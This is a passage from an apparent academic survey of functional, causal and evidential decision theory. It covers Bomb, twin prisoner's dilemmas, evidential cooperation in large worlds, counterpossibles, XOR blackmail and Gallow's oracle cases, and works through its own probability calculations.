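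Bentham's Bulldog adds a case in which nothing improbable has to happen. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates each sleeper to see whether she would painfully cut off her own leg, for no benefit, thirty years after waking. Its forecasts are 99.9% accurate, and it wakes only the people it predicts would do so. You have now been awake for thirty years. FDT implies that you should cut off your leg, because being disposed to do so made you more likely to wake up. He replies that the chance you are awake is already 100%.

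This is in one way a better objection than Bomb. An agent who takes Left and burns does so because of an extremely rare prediction error, and a defender of FDT can say that her policy served her well in all the other cases. An agent who cuts off her leg is in the usual situation for people with her policy, since the predictor forecast her choice correctly and woke her as a result. The case is structured like Parfit's hitchhiker, with a leg in place of $1,000. If waking is worth much more to her than the leg, the argument for paying the driver is also an argument for cutting off the leg.

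Schwarz had earlier described a milder example with no predictor. A man wonders whether to have children, knowing that they would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he values existing even if he is miserable. So FDT recommends having them, although he can hardly doubt that he exists.

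According to Bentham's Bulldog, people who reject FDT can grant that it is better, viewed from outside time, to be disposed to refuse blackmailers, but deny that a beneficial disposition makes the resulting act rational. He says that FDT supporters need an argument against this distinction, and that pointing to the richer agents is not one, because the theories disagree about which kind of utility matters. The same disagreement came up in an earlier exchange with Heighn, who defends FDT. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* lists four remaining disagreements, the first being whether it can be rational to act differently from the type of agent it is best to be.

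One reader who accepts theories like FDT commented on the essay that Bomb is a tough example, and that it is a bad idea to describe the agent as changing the past. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* keeps the recommendation without describing the agent that way. Its agent weeps, reaches for the safe box and finds that she can't take it, because she would be betraying her past self. The author regards it as an empirical question whether anyone could keep a commitment when the consequences are this bad. This account makes the act easier to imagine, but it doesn't show that the act is rational, because a person can understandably keep a promise that she has every reason to break.

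### Whether to believe the note

Both sides assume that the agent keeps believing what she has heard about the predictor. But if she is sure she will take Left, what she sees should make her doubt it. The following calculations are this report's own.

Suppose the agent began by giving one chance in a million to the possibility that the story about the predictor is false. If it is false, let there be an even chance that she would find a bomb in Left and a note like this one. If it is true and she is certain to take Left, she finds them only when the predictor errs, once in 10²⁴ cases. After she has seen them, the odds that the story is false are

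(10⁻⁶ × 1/2) / 10⁻²⁴ = 5 × 10¹⁷ to 1.

The exact inputs hardly matter. Even if her initial doubt had been one in a trillion, the odds would still be 5 × 10¹¹ to 1.

The argument for taking Left relies on the predictor being almost perfect, but an agent who is certain to take Left and sees the bomb has overwhelming evidence that the predictor is far from perfect. This doesn't happen in the transparent Newcomb problem. An agent who is certain to take both boxes and sees a million has seen an error that the predictor makes 1% of the time, so with the same initial doubt, the odds are still 20,000 to 1 that the story is true.

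She might also be wrong about what she will do. Suppose she had allowed one chance in a million that she would lose her nerve and take Right. If the story is true and she is going to lose her nerve, she was almost certain to find the bomb and the note. This explanation is then twice as probable as the story being false. She can prove the note's forecast wrong by taking Left, but a reliable predictor would not have written the note unless she was going to take Right.

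The remaining possibilities favour different acts:

| What may be going on | What it favours |
|---|---|
| The story is true and the predictor made a mistake | Right for CDT and EDT agents, Left for an FDT agent |
| The story is true and the agent will lose her nerve | Right for CDT and EDT agents, Left for an FDT agent |
| Somebody planted a real bomb and invented the predictor | Right on all three theories |
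| The predictor is reliable, but plants bombs for people she expects to take Left | Right on all three theories |
| The bomb is a dummy or a hallucination | Left, which saves $100 |
| The agent is the predictor's simulation | Left, if she cares about the real person's $100 |

An agent who acts on her current beliefs should take Left only if she is very confident that the bomb can't hurt her. If she puts *L* at $10 million, the chance of a real explosion has to be below about 1 in 100,000. Deciding that the story is probably false doesn't lower the chance nearly that far, since someone who lies about a predictor may well have a real bomb.

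An FDT agent could answer that she chooses her policy without updating on what she sees, but her initial doubt about the story still matters. Suppose that any bomb she finds is real, even if the story is false. If *d* is her initial credence that the story is false, a policy of taking Left gives her a probability of about *d*/2 of burning, and a policy of taking Right costs her about $100. She should therefore choose Right if *L* is more than about $200/*d*, unless *d* is so small that the predictor's own errors matter more.

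| Initial credence that the story is false | FDT favours Right if *L* is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | $10²⁶ |
| 1 in a million | $200 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $2 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $200,000 |

For most people, a one-in-a-thousand doubt about the predictor is enough for FDT to recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends burning only to people who trust the predictor more than almost anyone would.

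*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* raises the same worry in a footnote, saying that anyone who met such an unlikely scene in real life should rethink her assumptions and wonder whether she had gone mad. The paper then sets the worry aside because a hypothetical problem fixes the agent's beliefs in advance. That is a fair reply if the aim is to learn what FDT implies. According to FDT, an agent who is certain of the story and puts *L* below $10²⁶ should take Left, and MacAskill is entitled to find that absurd.

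This does not answer whether the agent's belief could be justified. By the rule of succession, she would need to observe about 10²⁴ correct predictions in a row to infer the error rate in the story. A predictor that had made one prediction every second since the Big Bang would have made fewer than 10¹⁸.

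## Matching calculators and reasoners who never meet

An agent can face the same choice as in Newcomb's problem when nobody is predicting anything. Yudkowsky and Soares open their paper with an example, the psychological twin prisoner's dilemma. An agent and her twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. The agent's payoffs are:

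| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The figures are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of a full box B. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

A CDT agent defects because she gets $1,000 more by defecting, whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates because her cooperating would be evidence that her twin cooperates too. An FDT agent cooperates because she thinks she is deciding the outcome of a single course of reasoning, which is the same in both rooms. Soares and Levinstein say that the agent controls her own algorithm, since she is free to cooperate or defect, and therefore also controls her twin's, which is the same algorithm.

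A CDT agent can accept that the algorithms are the same and still deny that she controls anything in the other room. Yudkowsky and Soares use the distinction between types and tokens to describe the disagreement. A word printed twice on a page is one type with two tokens. The CDT agent asks what would follow if this token of the decision were different, while the FDT agent asks what would follow if the type were different.

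*Operationalizing FDT*, an essay that tries to turn the theory into a usable procedure, describes a deterministic agent simulated three times in identical circumstances. Each copy can press a green button or do nothing. The agent gets $1,000 if at least two copies press, and loses $1 for each copy that does. The copies will all press or all do nothing, so pressing is worth $997. A CDT agent does nothing, because she gets the $1,000 anyway if the other two copies press, and her press cannot earn it if neither does.

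One reader of the essay pointed out that a CDT agent would press if she were less sure that the other two copies would act alike. She would judge pressing worthwhile if she thought the chance that exactly one of them presses was above one in a thousand. In this case, she does worse because she is certain that the copies match.

### Evidence about a distant reasoner

In the twin's dilemma, as in Newcomb's problem, a little confidence in the match is enough. Textbook prisoner's dilemmas have closer payoffs, such as 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. Let *m* be the agent's credence that the other player runs her decision function on the same problem and so will do what she does. Let *q* be the chance that the other player cooperates if this is false. Then:

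- Cooperating is worth 3*m* + 3(1 − *m*)*q*.
- Defecting is worth *m* + (1 − *m*)(1 + 4*q*).

An FDT agent therefore cooperates if

*m* > (1 + *q*)/(3 + *q*),

which lies between one third and one half. With the twin's payoffs, *m* has only to exceed one in a thousand. At ordinary stakes, then, she needs substantial evidence about the other player.

Yudkowsky and Soares use calculators to explain subjunctive dependence, but any two calculators on Earth probably owe their existence to many of the same historical events, so a common cause might explain why they agree. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore imagine someone discovering two working calculators on different sides of the universe, both performing the same calculation. The discoverer might suspect that humans and aliens had worked out arithmetic independently. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine two species that independently develop and adopt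 the same theory of rational choice. Laws of nature or mathematical structures might explain the convergence, they write, but the relationship need not be causal.

Someone who discovers two matching calculators, however, has seen both. *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) gives identical agents and perfect predictors as the classic sources of logical dependence, and in those cases the problem description stipulates the match. An agent who wonders whether it matches a distant stranger needs some other reason to think so.

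One possible ground for believing in the correlation is a shared origin. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, the July 2026 essay that proposed pragmatic FDT, notes that two copies of a program running on different machines compute the same function unless something like a timing error or a hardware fault interferes. Human twins are a weaker case. If both cooperate because their parents taught them to be generous, their upbringing explains the match much as the lesion in the smoking lesion problem explains the correlation between smoking and cancer. Even exact copies may answer differently without a fault in either if they have read different books since they separated. A function has to return the same output only for the same input.

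Reasoners with no common history might still arrive at the same argument, as the two species do. This is plausible for arithmetic, where a sum has only one right answer and anyone can check it, but less so for decision theory. Philosophers belong to the same species and share a literature, yet they disagree even about Newcomb's problem. An agent who finds the case for cooperating convincing has learned little about whether it would convince a stranger. If she thinks every distant reasoner is either an FDT agent facing her problem or a CDT agent who always defects, then *q* is zero and *m* is the proportion of FDT agents. With the textbook payoffs, she should cooperate only if *m* is more than a third.

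An agent that can compare its moves with another reasoner's has better evidence that their choices are correlated than an agent that never meets the other reasoner. In his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski imagines a robot playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas against an exact simulation of itself. Whenever the robot varies its moves, the copy varies its own in the same way. Demski suggests that the robot might find it easier to infer that it controls the copy than to work out that the two run on different computers and are causally independent.

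Game theorists also study games between computer programs that can read one another's source code, the subject of AXRP's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). According to *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, the programs in Moshe Tennenholtz's early work (2004) cooperated only if their code was identical, and later researchers designed programs that cooperate with others written differently. All of these programs need to read the other program's code, which an agent cannot do when the predictor's workings are hidden.

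### Cooperating with strangers across the universe

In a 2017 paper on what he called multiverse-wide cooperation, Oesterheld also considered agents who cannot read each other at all. He argued that a large enough universe probably contains many reasoners who think about such problems roughly as we do. Some of them care about what happens in places they will never reach, including ours. If an agent gives weight to their values when this requires little sacrifice, it is more likely that they are doing the same for hers. Each then gets more of what she wants than if everyone had pursued only their own values, even though they never negotiated.

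"More likely" here is meant in the EDT sense, that the agent's choice is evidence about what similar reasoners choose. Oesterheld built on the idea of superrationality, Douglas Hofstadter's name for cooperating because sufficiently similar players will reach the same conclusion. The proposal is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL.

*Operationalizing FDT* treats ECL as compelling in context but leaves open rejecting it on reflection, and considers it more relevant to humans than the twin's dilemma. It adds that commitments cannot secure this kind of cooperation, because people are "born into" the situation. A CDT agent has no reason to take part, since its commitments cannot affect a reasoner in a distant galaxy the way a commitment to pay Parfit's driver can affect the driver's forecast.

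The main difficulty is that nobody knows how strong the correlation is. Suppose that cooperating costs the agent *c*, and that each of *N* distant reasoners would benefit her by *b* if they cooperated. Let Δ be the average amount by which her cooperating raises the probability that one of them cooperates. An EDT agent should cooperate if

*N* × Δ × *b* > *c*.

If there are a billion such reasoners and each could give her a millionth of what she gives up by cooperating, she should cooperate if Δ is above one in a thousand. If Δ is one in a hundred, she expects to get back ten times what she gives up. If it is one in ten thousand, she expects to get back only a tenth. A large *N* makes a small correlation more valuable, but it doesn't help her find out what the correlation is, and she will never have a record of what distant reasoners did after people like her cooperated.

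She can't estimate Δ from how similar she is to other people either. Much of what she shares with other reasoners, such as being able to follow an argument, is the same whether she cooperates or defects. Δ depends on the share of them who choose as she does because the same consideration decides both choices. Any who tend to do the opposite lower Δ.

### Whether two systems run the same algorithm

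Even inspecting the other reasoner might not settle whether it runs the agent's algorithm. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that there is no fact about whether two reasoners run the same algorithm. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. If the sign means the same thing in both places, the foreign calculator works out a sum and then outputs the negative of the answer, which is a different algorithm. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

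MacAskill thinks there are only two physical processes, and that which algorithm each one runs depends on how someone chooses to interpret the symbols. He draws the same conclusion about a predictor that simulates the agent. FDT recommends taking one box if the predictor is interpreted as having run her algorithm, and two boxes otherwise.

He also worries that matches are too easy to find. On most accounts, a physical process computes a function if its physical states map onto the steps of the computation, and a given process usually allows many such mappings. Some process underlying the US economy might therefore match FDT's algorithm. An FDT agent who imagined her algorithm returning a different answer would then have to imagine a different economy too, even though the economy has nothing to do with her choice.

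One reader replied that the two calculators are clearly equivalent under a relabelling, just as they would be if they used different number systems. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* makes the same reply. The relabelling keeps the inputs the same and flips the sign of every output. The agent doesn't need to know what the foreign calculator's makers intended.

This reply is effective because it replaces the question of whether the two systems are the same with the question of how their outputs correspond. Suppose the agent's twin has a fault that reverses her final answer, so that she defects whenever the agent cooperates and cooperates whenever the agent defects. The two are equivalent under a relabelling that swaps the acts. An FDT agent who knows this should defect, since defecting brings $1,001,000 and cooperating brings nothing. But she has to know which relabelling holds,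 and if she cannot observe the other system, she cannot decide how to act from the mere fact that some relabelling exists.

A relabelling that makes two systems match often exists by chance. Suppose the agent and another system each face ten situations, and the agent cooperates in exactly five. If she can pair up the situations however she likes, she can make any system that also cooperates in five match her perfectly. A system that answered at random would cooperate in exactly five about a quarter of the time, since 252 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers contain five cooperations. If she decides beforehand which situations and acts correspond, a random system has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching. MacAskill's objection therefore returns as the question of which relabellings should count.

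*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* argues that only exploitable relabellings count. To exploit one, the agent must understand the inputs and outputs on both sides, and how changing her own responses would change what she gets. The essay notes that nobody has proposed a plausible relabelling of this kind between a person's brain and the US economy. This answers the economy example but gives little support to cooperation with distant strangers, because an agent who can neither test such a relabelling nor find another reason to think it probable falls back on CDT and defects.

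Demski replied to MacAskill that a Bayesian already treats the probabilities in a decision problem as subjective, so she could treat dependence as subjective too. He also thinks other questions, such as whether an organism is suffering, require facts about which computation a system is running. He conceded that extra indeterminacy is a drawback, and that a successful theory must not make the economy depend on the agent's choice.

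### Supposing that a function had a different output

Even if an agent is satisfied that her twin computes her decision function, she must still evaluate a counterpossible to compare her options. She has to ask what would happen if the function returned an act that it does not in fact return. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill suggests that in the closest world where 6288 plus 1048 is not 7336, the laws of nature would be radically different, because they rely on mathematics. There might be no atoms or electrons, and nothing of value. If every act but one leads to a world like that, the agent learns nothing useful from comparing them.

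Demski replied that causal theorists have the same problem, since physics is mathematics. A reader objected that there is a well-defined answer to what would happen if a physical system's state suddenly changed. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument.

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek questions both parts of the complaint against FDT. He denies that the theory always needs counterpossibles, and he thinks the problem is solvable where it does. He is a causal decision theorist but grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument.

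He begins with an ambiguity in the phrase "the agent's decision algorithm", which the phrase "the number of planets" shares. The number eight could not have been seven, but there could have been seven planets. Let δ be the function the agent actually uses. On the *de re* reading, supposing that her algorithm had a different output means supposing that δ did, which is impossible. On the *de dicto* reading, it means supposing that whichever function she was using had a different output. This is false but possible, since she could have been using another function.

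Kocurek thinks the *de dicto* reading is arguably enough to produce the verdicts FDT's supporters want, including one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion case. It also suits most people better, because they cannot observe their own decision-making and do not know which function they use.

The two readings give the same values if the agent satisfies a condition that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness, along with some modest assumptions. Write δ̂ for whichever function she uses, and P(x ‖ y) for the probability of *x* on the supposition that *y*. The condition is

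P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ̂ recommends *a*) = P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ recommends *a*) = 1.

She remains certain which algorithm she uses, whatever she imagines it recommending. Few people meet this condition. Kocurek mentions someone who has learned her algorithm from years of therapy or brain scans, and a decision theorist so convinced of a theory that she is certain she would follow it whatever it recommended. Artificial agents with access to their source code may also meet the condition, and FDT's developers had such agents in mind.

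The *de dicto* reading is less helpful for reasoners who never meet. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent had been using a different algorithm, the predictor could have detected the difference. If twins got their algorithms from the same source, whatever gave one a different algorithm might have given it to the other too. But no such link exists between two species that discovered a theory independently. If a human had been using a different algorithm, the alien would still have been using its original one. On this reading, the human should treat the alien's choice as fixed and defect, as a CDT agent would. To apply the reading, she has to know either what the other system detects about her or how it got its own algorithm.

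Cooperation between the two species therefore needs the *de re* reading, which in turn needs counterpossibles. Schwarz has objected that counterpossibles may conflict with the laws of probability. An agent who supposes that a contradiction is true seems to give probability 1 both to a sentence and to its negation, although the two probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek replies that this confuses two uses of "not". The theorist uses the word in its classical sense when she states the laws, but the agent may use it differently inside her supposition. As long as the laws hold for the theorist's "not", the agent's suppositions can still have proper probabilities.

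The same idea suggests how she could judge which counterpossibles are true. She reinterprets the words so that her impossible supposition is true, then checks what else is true on that interpretation. People can already reason about what words might have meant, so the method requires no insight into impossible worlds. Kocurek admits that the problem in a sense remains, since there are vastly many interpretations, only a few are reasonable, and context determines which.

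For an agent and her twin, the result depends on the choice of interpretation. If she uses the word "δ" for both their functions, reinterpreting it changes her twin's choice along with hers. If she has a separate word for whatever function her twin computes, she can reinterpret one word and leave the other alone. She therefore has to decide that the two functions are the same before she applies the method. Kocurek also suggests that artificial agents could learn from experience which ways of handling counterpossibles bring them the most utility, but this would require feedback, which distant reasoners do not give.

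### A logical do-operator

*Operationalizing FDT* tries to define the operation an FDT agent performs when she sets her function's output. Its example is Parfit's hitchhiker, with a ride worth 1,000 and a payment of 1. The agent sets "my algorithm pays" to yes, infers that the driver will save her, and gets 999. If she sets it to no, she gets 0.

In a logical graph, an agent can already have observed things downstream of her act, which is impossible in a causal graph because everything downstream is in the future. The hitchhiker, for example, already knows that she is in town, which is downstream of whether her algorithm pays. If she keeps that observation fixed, she has no reason to pay, so in the essay she forgets everything she has observed downstream before she sets the algorithm's output. The essay's author is undecided about whether she should also cut the arrows leading into that output,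 as Pearl's operator would.

For distant reasoners, it matters a great deal whether the agent cuts the arrows into her own output. Suppose one logical fact, such as which decision theory has the best arguments, influences what both species conclude. The graph has an arrow from that fact to each species' output. If the agent cuts the arrow into her own output, supposing that she cooperates gives her no information about the other species. If she leaves it, supposing that she cooperates changes her view of which theory has the best arguments, and so of what the other species will do. This is presumably why the author expects the version without cutting to behave more like ECL.

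That version has an awkward consequence in another case. Suppose the agent finds a proof that she will either die soon or set fire to $10, but not both. Burning the money has no logical influence on whether she dies, so with cutting she keeps it. Without cutting, she burns it because doing so would be good news.

The agent also needs a way to construct the graph. The essay proposes that she write down an intuitive guess, check whether her probabilities for the logical facts show the pattern of independence that the graph implies, and revise the graph until they do. This works only while she is uncertain, because her probabilities show no correlation between two facts she already knows for sure. In that case, she could return to what she believed before she knew them. One way is to consult the earlier probabilities of a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical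 claims and improves them as it computes.

She could instead compare proofs. On this proposal, two claims are related if their shortest proofs share structure, so that a proof of both is shorter than the two separate proofs combined. The proposal is also meant to cover arguments that fall short of proof. A reader objected that the test seems to detect only positive dependence, since having a proof of one claim never makes another harder to prove.

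Correlated copies also complicate how an agent learns from experience. If she gives more weight to possibilities in which more copies of her exist, and then credits her choice with what all those copies do, she counts the copies twice. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, where a fair coin determines whether someone wakes once or twice, such an agent bets at odds of 4 to 1. The essay avoids this by having her update only on logical arguments, not on observations. But she must then treat working out a sum herself differently from reading the answer off an external calculator, a distinction the author calls arbitrary and ugly.

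An agent cannot use the recipe to work out how she is linked to a reasoner whose workings are hidden. Suppose her graph contains only "my algorithm cooperates" and "the distant reasoner's algorithm cooperates", and she thinks these are correlated. An arrow in either direction would fit, and so would a common source. The author acknowledges that different graphs can fit the same probabilities, but expects that in a graph with enough other facts, some of them will distinguish between the possibilities. To use such facts here, the agent has to know something about how the other algorithm works. To compare proofs, she has to know even more, because she can't prove anything about what the two algorithms return without a description of both.

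### Ruling out contaminated worlds

*Contaminated Worlds Theory* starts from the observation that an impossible supposition can mean many things. If 6288 plus 1048 were not 7336, any of these might be the reason:

- The claim is literally true, and subtracting the same number from both sides shows that 0 is not equal to 0.
- Addition works normally except on this one pair of numbers.
- The plus sign stands for a different operation, such as subtraction.
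- The numeral 1048 refers to some other number.
- Numerals to the left of the equals sign are in base 10 and those to the right are in base 16, so that the answer is written 1CA8.

If FDT recommended two-boxing, it might be a different procedure or the same procedure with one exception, or "FDT" might name something else. The supposition leaves open which of these would be true, and how a change in an abstract function would affect a physical predictor.

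The essay then takes up another of Schwarz's objections, which is based on the classical rule that anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, then from the supposition that it recommends two-boxing one can prove that box B is empty, that it contains a million, and that it contains a round square. The essay proposes that the agent treat this as a sign that the supposed world is "contaminated" and discard it, which leaves only the acts that FDT really recommends.

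Logicians use a related test to show that a formal system is consistent. They look for a formula that the system cannot prove, since an inconsistent system proves every formula. The author doubts that the test will carry over easily, because FDT has no axioms yet, failing to find a consistency proof does not show that a system is inconsistent, and results by Gödel and Turing limit what any such procedure can establish. The author calls the idea speculative and says that it probably won't work.

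The test that discards contaminated worlds is also circular. An FDT agent is supposed to decide by comparing her options, but the test leaves her only one. A CDT agent could apply the same test to the twin's dilemma. Her function returns "defect", so the test would discard the world where it returns "cooperate" as contaminated, leaving only defecting.

To carry out the test, an agent needs a formal description of her own function. If she discovers from it that her function returns "defect", supposing that it returns "cooperate" creates a contradiction, from which she can prove both that her twin cooperates and that her twin defects. She learns what her twin does only in the case where her function returns "defect", and only if she already knows that the twin computes the same function.

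## Trusted informants: the termite letter and the oracle

An agent who can neither inspect a predictor nor compare its answers with her own may still be able to rely on an honest informant. If the informant tells her that her act will match some other event, and she has excellent reason to believe this, she can be certain of the match even if nothing she does has any bearing on the event.

### The termite letter

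Yudkowsky and Soares give an example that Soares and Benja Fallenstein devised in 2015. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how she would respond to a letter. The predictor sends the letter, which explains this rule, if and only if exactly one of the following holds:

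- She has no termites, and she will pay the predictor $1,000 when the letter comes.
- She has termites, and she will not pay.

For simplicity, the predictor never makes a mistake. The letter has come. Should she pay?

Philosophers call the case XOR blackmail, after the logical "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two claims is true. In the entry *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects that this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The predictor did not bring the termites and does not threaten to do anything if she refuses.

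An EDT agent pays. Given that the letter is true, she expects to lose $1,000 if she pays, since paying means she has no termites, and $1,000,000 if she refuses, since refusing means she has them. How common termites are makes no difference to her unless she was already certain whether she had them.

It does matter to someone comparing policies before any letter has come. If one house in a hundred has termites, the policies work out like this:

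| Policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

Termites cost her $10,000 on average under either policy. A policy of paying costs another $990 on average (0.99 × $1,000), because the predictor then sends the letter whenever her house is sound. Soares and Levinstein point out that paying affects only the circumstances in which the predictor sends the letter, and does not improve her situation.

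CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. A CDT agent refuses because paying cannot affect whether she already has termites. An FDT agent refuses because she believes the output of her decision function influences whether the letter comes, but not whether she has termites.

Suppose a CDT agent and an FDT agent each have termites, have received the letter and have refused to pay. The CDT agent thinks that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and had termites, so the infallible predictor would have been wrong. The FDT agent thinks that if she had been going to pay, the letter would never have come. Both think the house would have had termites anyway.

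### How selection produces the match

In a hypothetical group of 200 homeowners, 100 would pay on receiving the letter and 100 would refuse. One house in each group of 100 has termites. The predictor writes to the 99 payers with sound houses and to the one refuser with termites. Among these 100 people, willingness to pay is perfectly correlated with having a sound house. Among the 100 who get no letter, the correlation is reversed, since the one payer has termites and the 99 refusers don't. Across all 200 homeowners, willingness to pay is uncorrelated with having termites.

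The recipients' acts match the state of their houses only because of how the predictor chose the recipients. Statisticians call this selection bias. An informant who knows about an event and can forecast an act can truthfully announce that the two match by speaking only when they do. The informant could do this with termites and a payment, or with an asteroid's orbit and the next movement of someone's head, without influencing the event or the act.

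The homeowner could not detect the selection from a record of past letters. If she looked up everyone who had ever received one, she would find that every payer had a sound house and every refuser had termites, a better record than the 99% accuracy usual in Newcomb's problem. She would also have to look up the people who never received a letter to discover that payers get termites as often as refusers.

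Knowing her own reasons doesn't help an EDT agent here, although Eells argued that it does in realistic versions of Newcomb's problem. The termites don't influence her reasons. Her act is evidence about the termites only because the letter is true, and that holds however well she knows herself.

Jeffrey's ratifiability test doesn't help either, because the letter concerns what she will do, not what she will decide. Suppose she has decided to pay. If she then failed to pay by accident, the truth of the letter would imply that she had termites, so she has no reason to wish she had decided otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she would refuse if she were already certain of refusing, because she could not assign a value to paying. But someone else would first have to work out that refusing was best and convince her that she would refuse. They agree with James Joyce that a theory that needs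 such help can't be the correct theory of rational choice.

An EDT agent may pay even if the predictor is sometimes wrong. Suppose 1% of houses have termites, the predictor's forecasts are right 99% of the time, and it writes whenever it believes that exactly one of the two conditions holds. Of the people who would refuse, 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99% have termites and receive the letter. Another 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.99% have sound houses and receive it because the predictor wrongly expected them to pay. Half of the refusers with letters therefore have termites, compared with about one in 10,000 of the payers with letters. An EDT agent expects to lose $500,000 by refusing and about $1,102 by paying. At this termite rate, she pays whenever the predictor's accuracy is above about 51.3%.

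### How an evidential theorist might reply

The best defence of paying is that, among people who have received the letter, those who pay lose less. With an infallible predictor, they lose $1,000, while those who refuse lose $1,000,000. Evidential theorists recommend one-boxing partly because one-boxers end up richer, and the same reasoning favours paying. The average losses of $10,990 and $10,000 include cases in which no letter comes, but the agent knows that she has received one.

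This is a good reply to a causal theorist. A CDT agent who takes both glass boxes ignores a similar average, so she can't use the policy figures against EDT and has to rely on her view that only the effects of an act matter. An FDT agent can use the figures, since she leaves the thousand in the glass box for the same reason she refuses to pay.

But the defence has the awkward consequence that an EDT agent would turn down a free termite inspection, just as she would pay for a blindfold in front of the glass boxes. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and someone offers her the inspection before she decides whether to pay. Once she knew the result, she would have no reason to pay, so accepting the inspection means refusing to pay. She therefore expects to lose $500,000 if she looks and $1,102 if she pays without looking.

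An evidential theorist could instead have the agent choose the policy that looked best before the letter came. She then refuses to pay and still one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. But she also has to follow her policy when she can see that it will cost her money. She would leave the thousand in the glass box, and if she was certain of the predictor's story, she would take the box with the bomb. The theory also needs to specify the standpoint from which she chooses, because she would still pay if she chose her policy after opening the letter.

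### An oracle's testimony

In the termite case, the agent knows the predictor's rule for sending letters. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* considers the oracle, an informant she knows much less about. The oracle could be a time traveller, a crystal ball or a prophetic dream. The agent trusts the oracle's testimony about the future as she would trust an ordinary person's testimony about the past. The oracle's eyes might detect tachyons, hypothetical particles that travel faster than light, or God might whisper in the oracle's ear. Gallow says the mechanism is unimportant, but he specifies that the future events cause the oracle's reports.

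In one of his examples, it is Christmas Eve and Santa has left one gift for the agent and another for her sister. One contains a popular toy and the other a lump of coal. The agent can put a decorative sticker on either gift, but this doesn't affect who opens which. The oracle tells her that the gift she puts the sticker on will contain the toy.

J. T. Roberts, who introduced cases of this kind in an unpublished paper, argues that putting the sticker on her own gift is a rational way for her to get the toy. He concludes that doing so causes Santa to have given it to her. Gallow rejects both claims.

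Gallow holds Santa's gift fixed and lets the oracle's report vary. He argues that the agent can't hold fixed everything that causally precedes her choice, because her choice helps to cause the report, which may in turn influence her choice. He admits that it is tempting to agree with Roberts, holding the report fixed and letting the gift vary. On that reasoning, the oracle has already spoken, so it seems that it would have said the same thing if the agent had put the sticker on her sister's gift, and since the oracle speaks truly, Santa would then have given the toy to the sister.

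Suppose that before the oracle spoke, the agent thought each gift was equally likely to contain the toy and that she was equally likely to put the sticker on either one. The oracle's report leaves two possibilities, each with probability one half. Either she has the toy and puts the sticker on her own gift, or her sister has it and she puts the sticker on her sister's gift. According to CDT, her chance of having the toy is one half wherever she puts the sticker, so she has no reason to put it on one gift rather than the other.

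In a theory Christopher Hitchcock proposed in 2016, the agent takes these steps in a different order. She first supposes that she has put the sticker on her own gift, and only then takes account of the oracle's report, which makes it certain that she has the toy. If she instead supposes that she has put it on her sister's gift, the report makes it certain that she has the coal. The theory therefore recommends putting the sticker on her own gift, as EDT does.

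Gallow argues against this by imagining someone who can see inside the gifts. Suppose the sister is the one choosing, she values the toy at $100, and she has to pay $90 to put the sticker on her own gift. The person who can see inside would think she was wasting $90, whichever gift held the toy. On Gallow's view, she controls what she should believe about the toy and mistakes this for control over the toy itself.

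Someone who could see inside the homeowner's walls would also advise her not to pay, whatever they saw. A one-boxer can agree about both the sticker and the termites without accepting Gallow's test in general, because the test also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### What foreknowledge shows about causal decision theory

David Lewis thought decisions made with foreknowledge were "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". Gallow argues that they raise no new problem for CDT. He thinks some of the apparent problems are about how to suppose that one had acted differently, and that others also arise without an oracle.

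Suppose someone is about to toss a fair coin and offers the agent a bet that wins her $100 on heads and loses her $50 on tails. The oracle tells her the coin will land tails. If she evaluates the bet using the coin's chances, she expects to gain $25 and accepts, whatever the oracle has told her. Gallow agrees that accepting would be terrible advice. He proposes that when she supposes she has acted differently, she should hold fixed everything her act doesn't causally influence. If the coin lands tails, it would also have landed tails had she bet. A CDT agent who trusts the oracle then expects to lose $50 by betting, and declines.

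Knowing what to do is harder when the oracle's report is about something that does depend on the agent's choice. Suppose a pauper has to go into battle. She has a 90% chance of surviving with armour and a 10% chance without it, but the armour would cost her life savings. The oracle tells her that she will survive. On Gallow's scale, surviving with her savings is worth 11, surviving without them 10, dying with them 1 and dying without them 0.

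The oracle has told her that she will survive, but not that she will survive whatever she does. If she buys the armour, it may be the reason she survives, so the prediction doesn't make buying it pointless.

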